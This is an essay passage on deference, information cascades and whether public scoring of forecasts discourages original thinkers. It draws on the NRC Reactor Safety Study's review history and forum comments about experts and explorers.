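Disclosure doesn't always improve the answer. If the first speaker's 50% was correct, the cascade left the tenth person closer to the truth than disclosure did. Naming the people one defers to may also strengthen cascades, because newcomers can see who is most influential and defer to them for that reason. *Dangers of deference* warns that choosing whom to trust by their influence makes all the other problems worse.

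The most serious worry is that public scoring silences original thinkers. Ngo complained that it favours people who adjust toward the consensus before they speak, and the reactor study offers some evidence that criticism of a number can discourage the work behind it. NRC historian Thomas Wellock, in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes a later NRC official who recalled that the 1979 decision "had a chilling effect on the staff." This happened even though the reviewers had praised the method and the NRC had officially encouraged its use. Wellock credits the Three Mile Island accident with reviving the method.

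This is one official's memory, and the staff may have been reacting more to public embarrassment than to the review. Headlines reported that the NRC had called the study unreliable but left out that it wanted more studies like it. Still, an institution that publishes separate verdicts should expect people to remember the worst one, and may have to reward the insight with something more tangible than praise, such as money for further research.

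Another way to protect original thinkers is to let them publish arguments without probabilities. Lewis and colleagues recommended something similar for reactors. Where data were lacking, analysts could still describe how an accident might unfold and state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to give a number nobody could estimate. Someone could abuse this freedom by implying that disaster is nearly certain without ever risking a bad score. Readers can guard against that by giving credit for the argument but not for accuracy.

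People can also say what role they are playing. In a comment on Cotton-Barratt's post, a reader called Emrik wrote that experts should protect their independent impressions so that others can safely defer to them, while explorers look for neglected ideas and accept that they will be wrong more often. He thought people making high-stakes decisions should use all the evidence they can get, including other people's opinions. Emrik called himself an explorer and "not safe to defer to."
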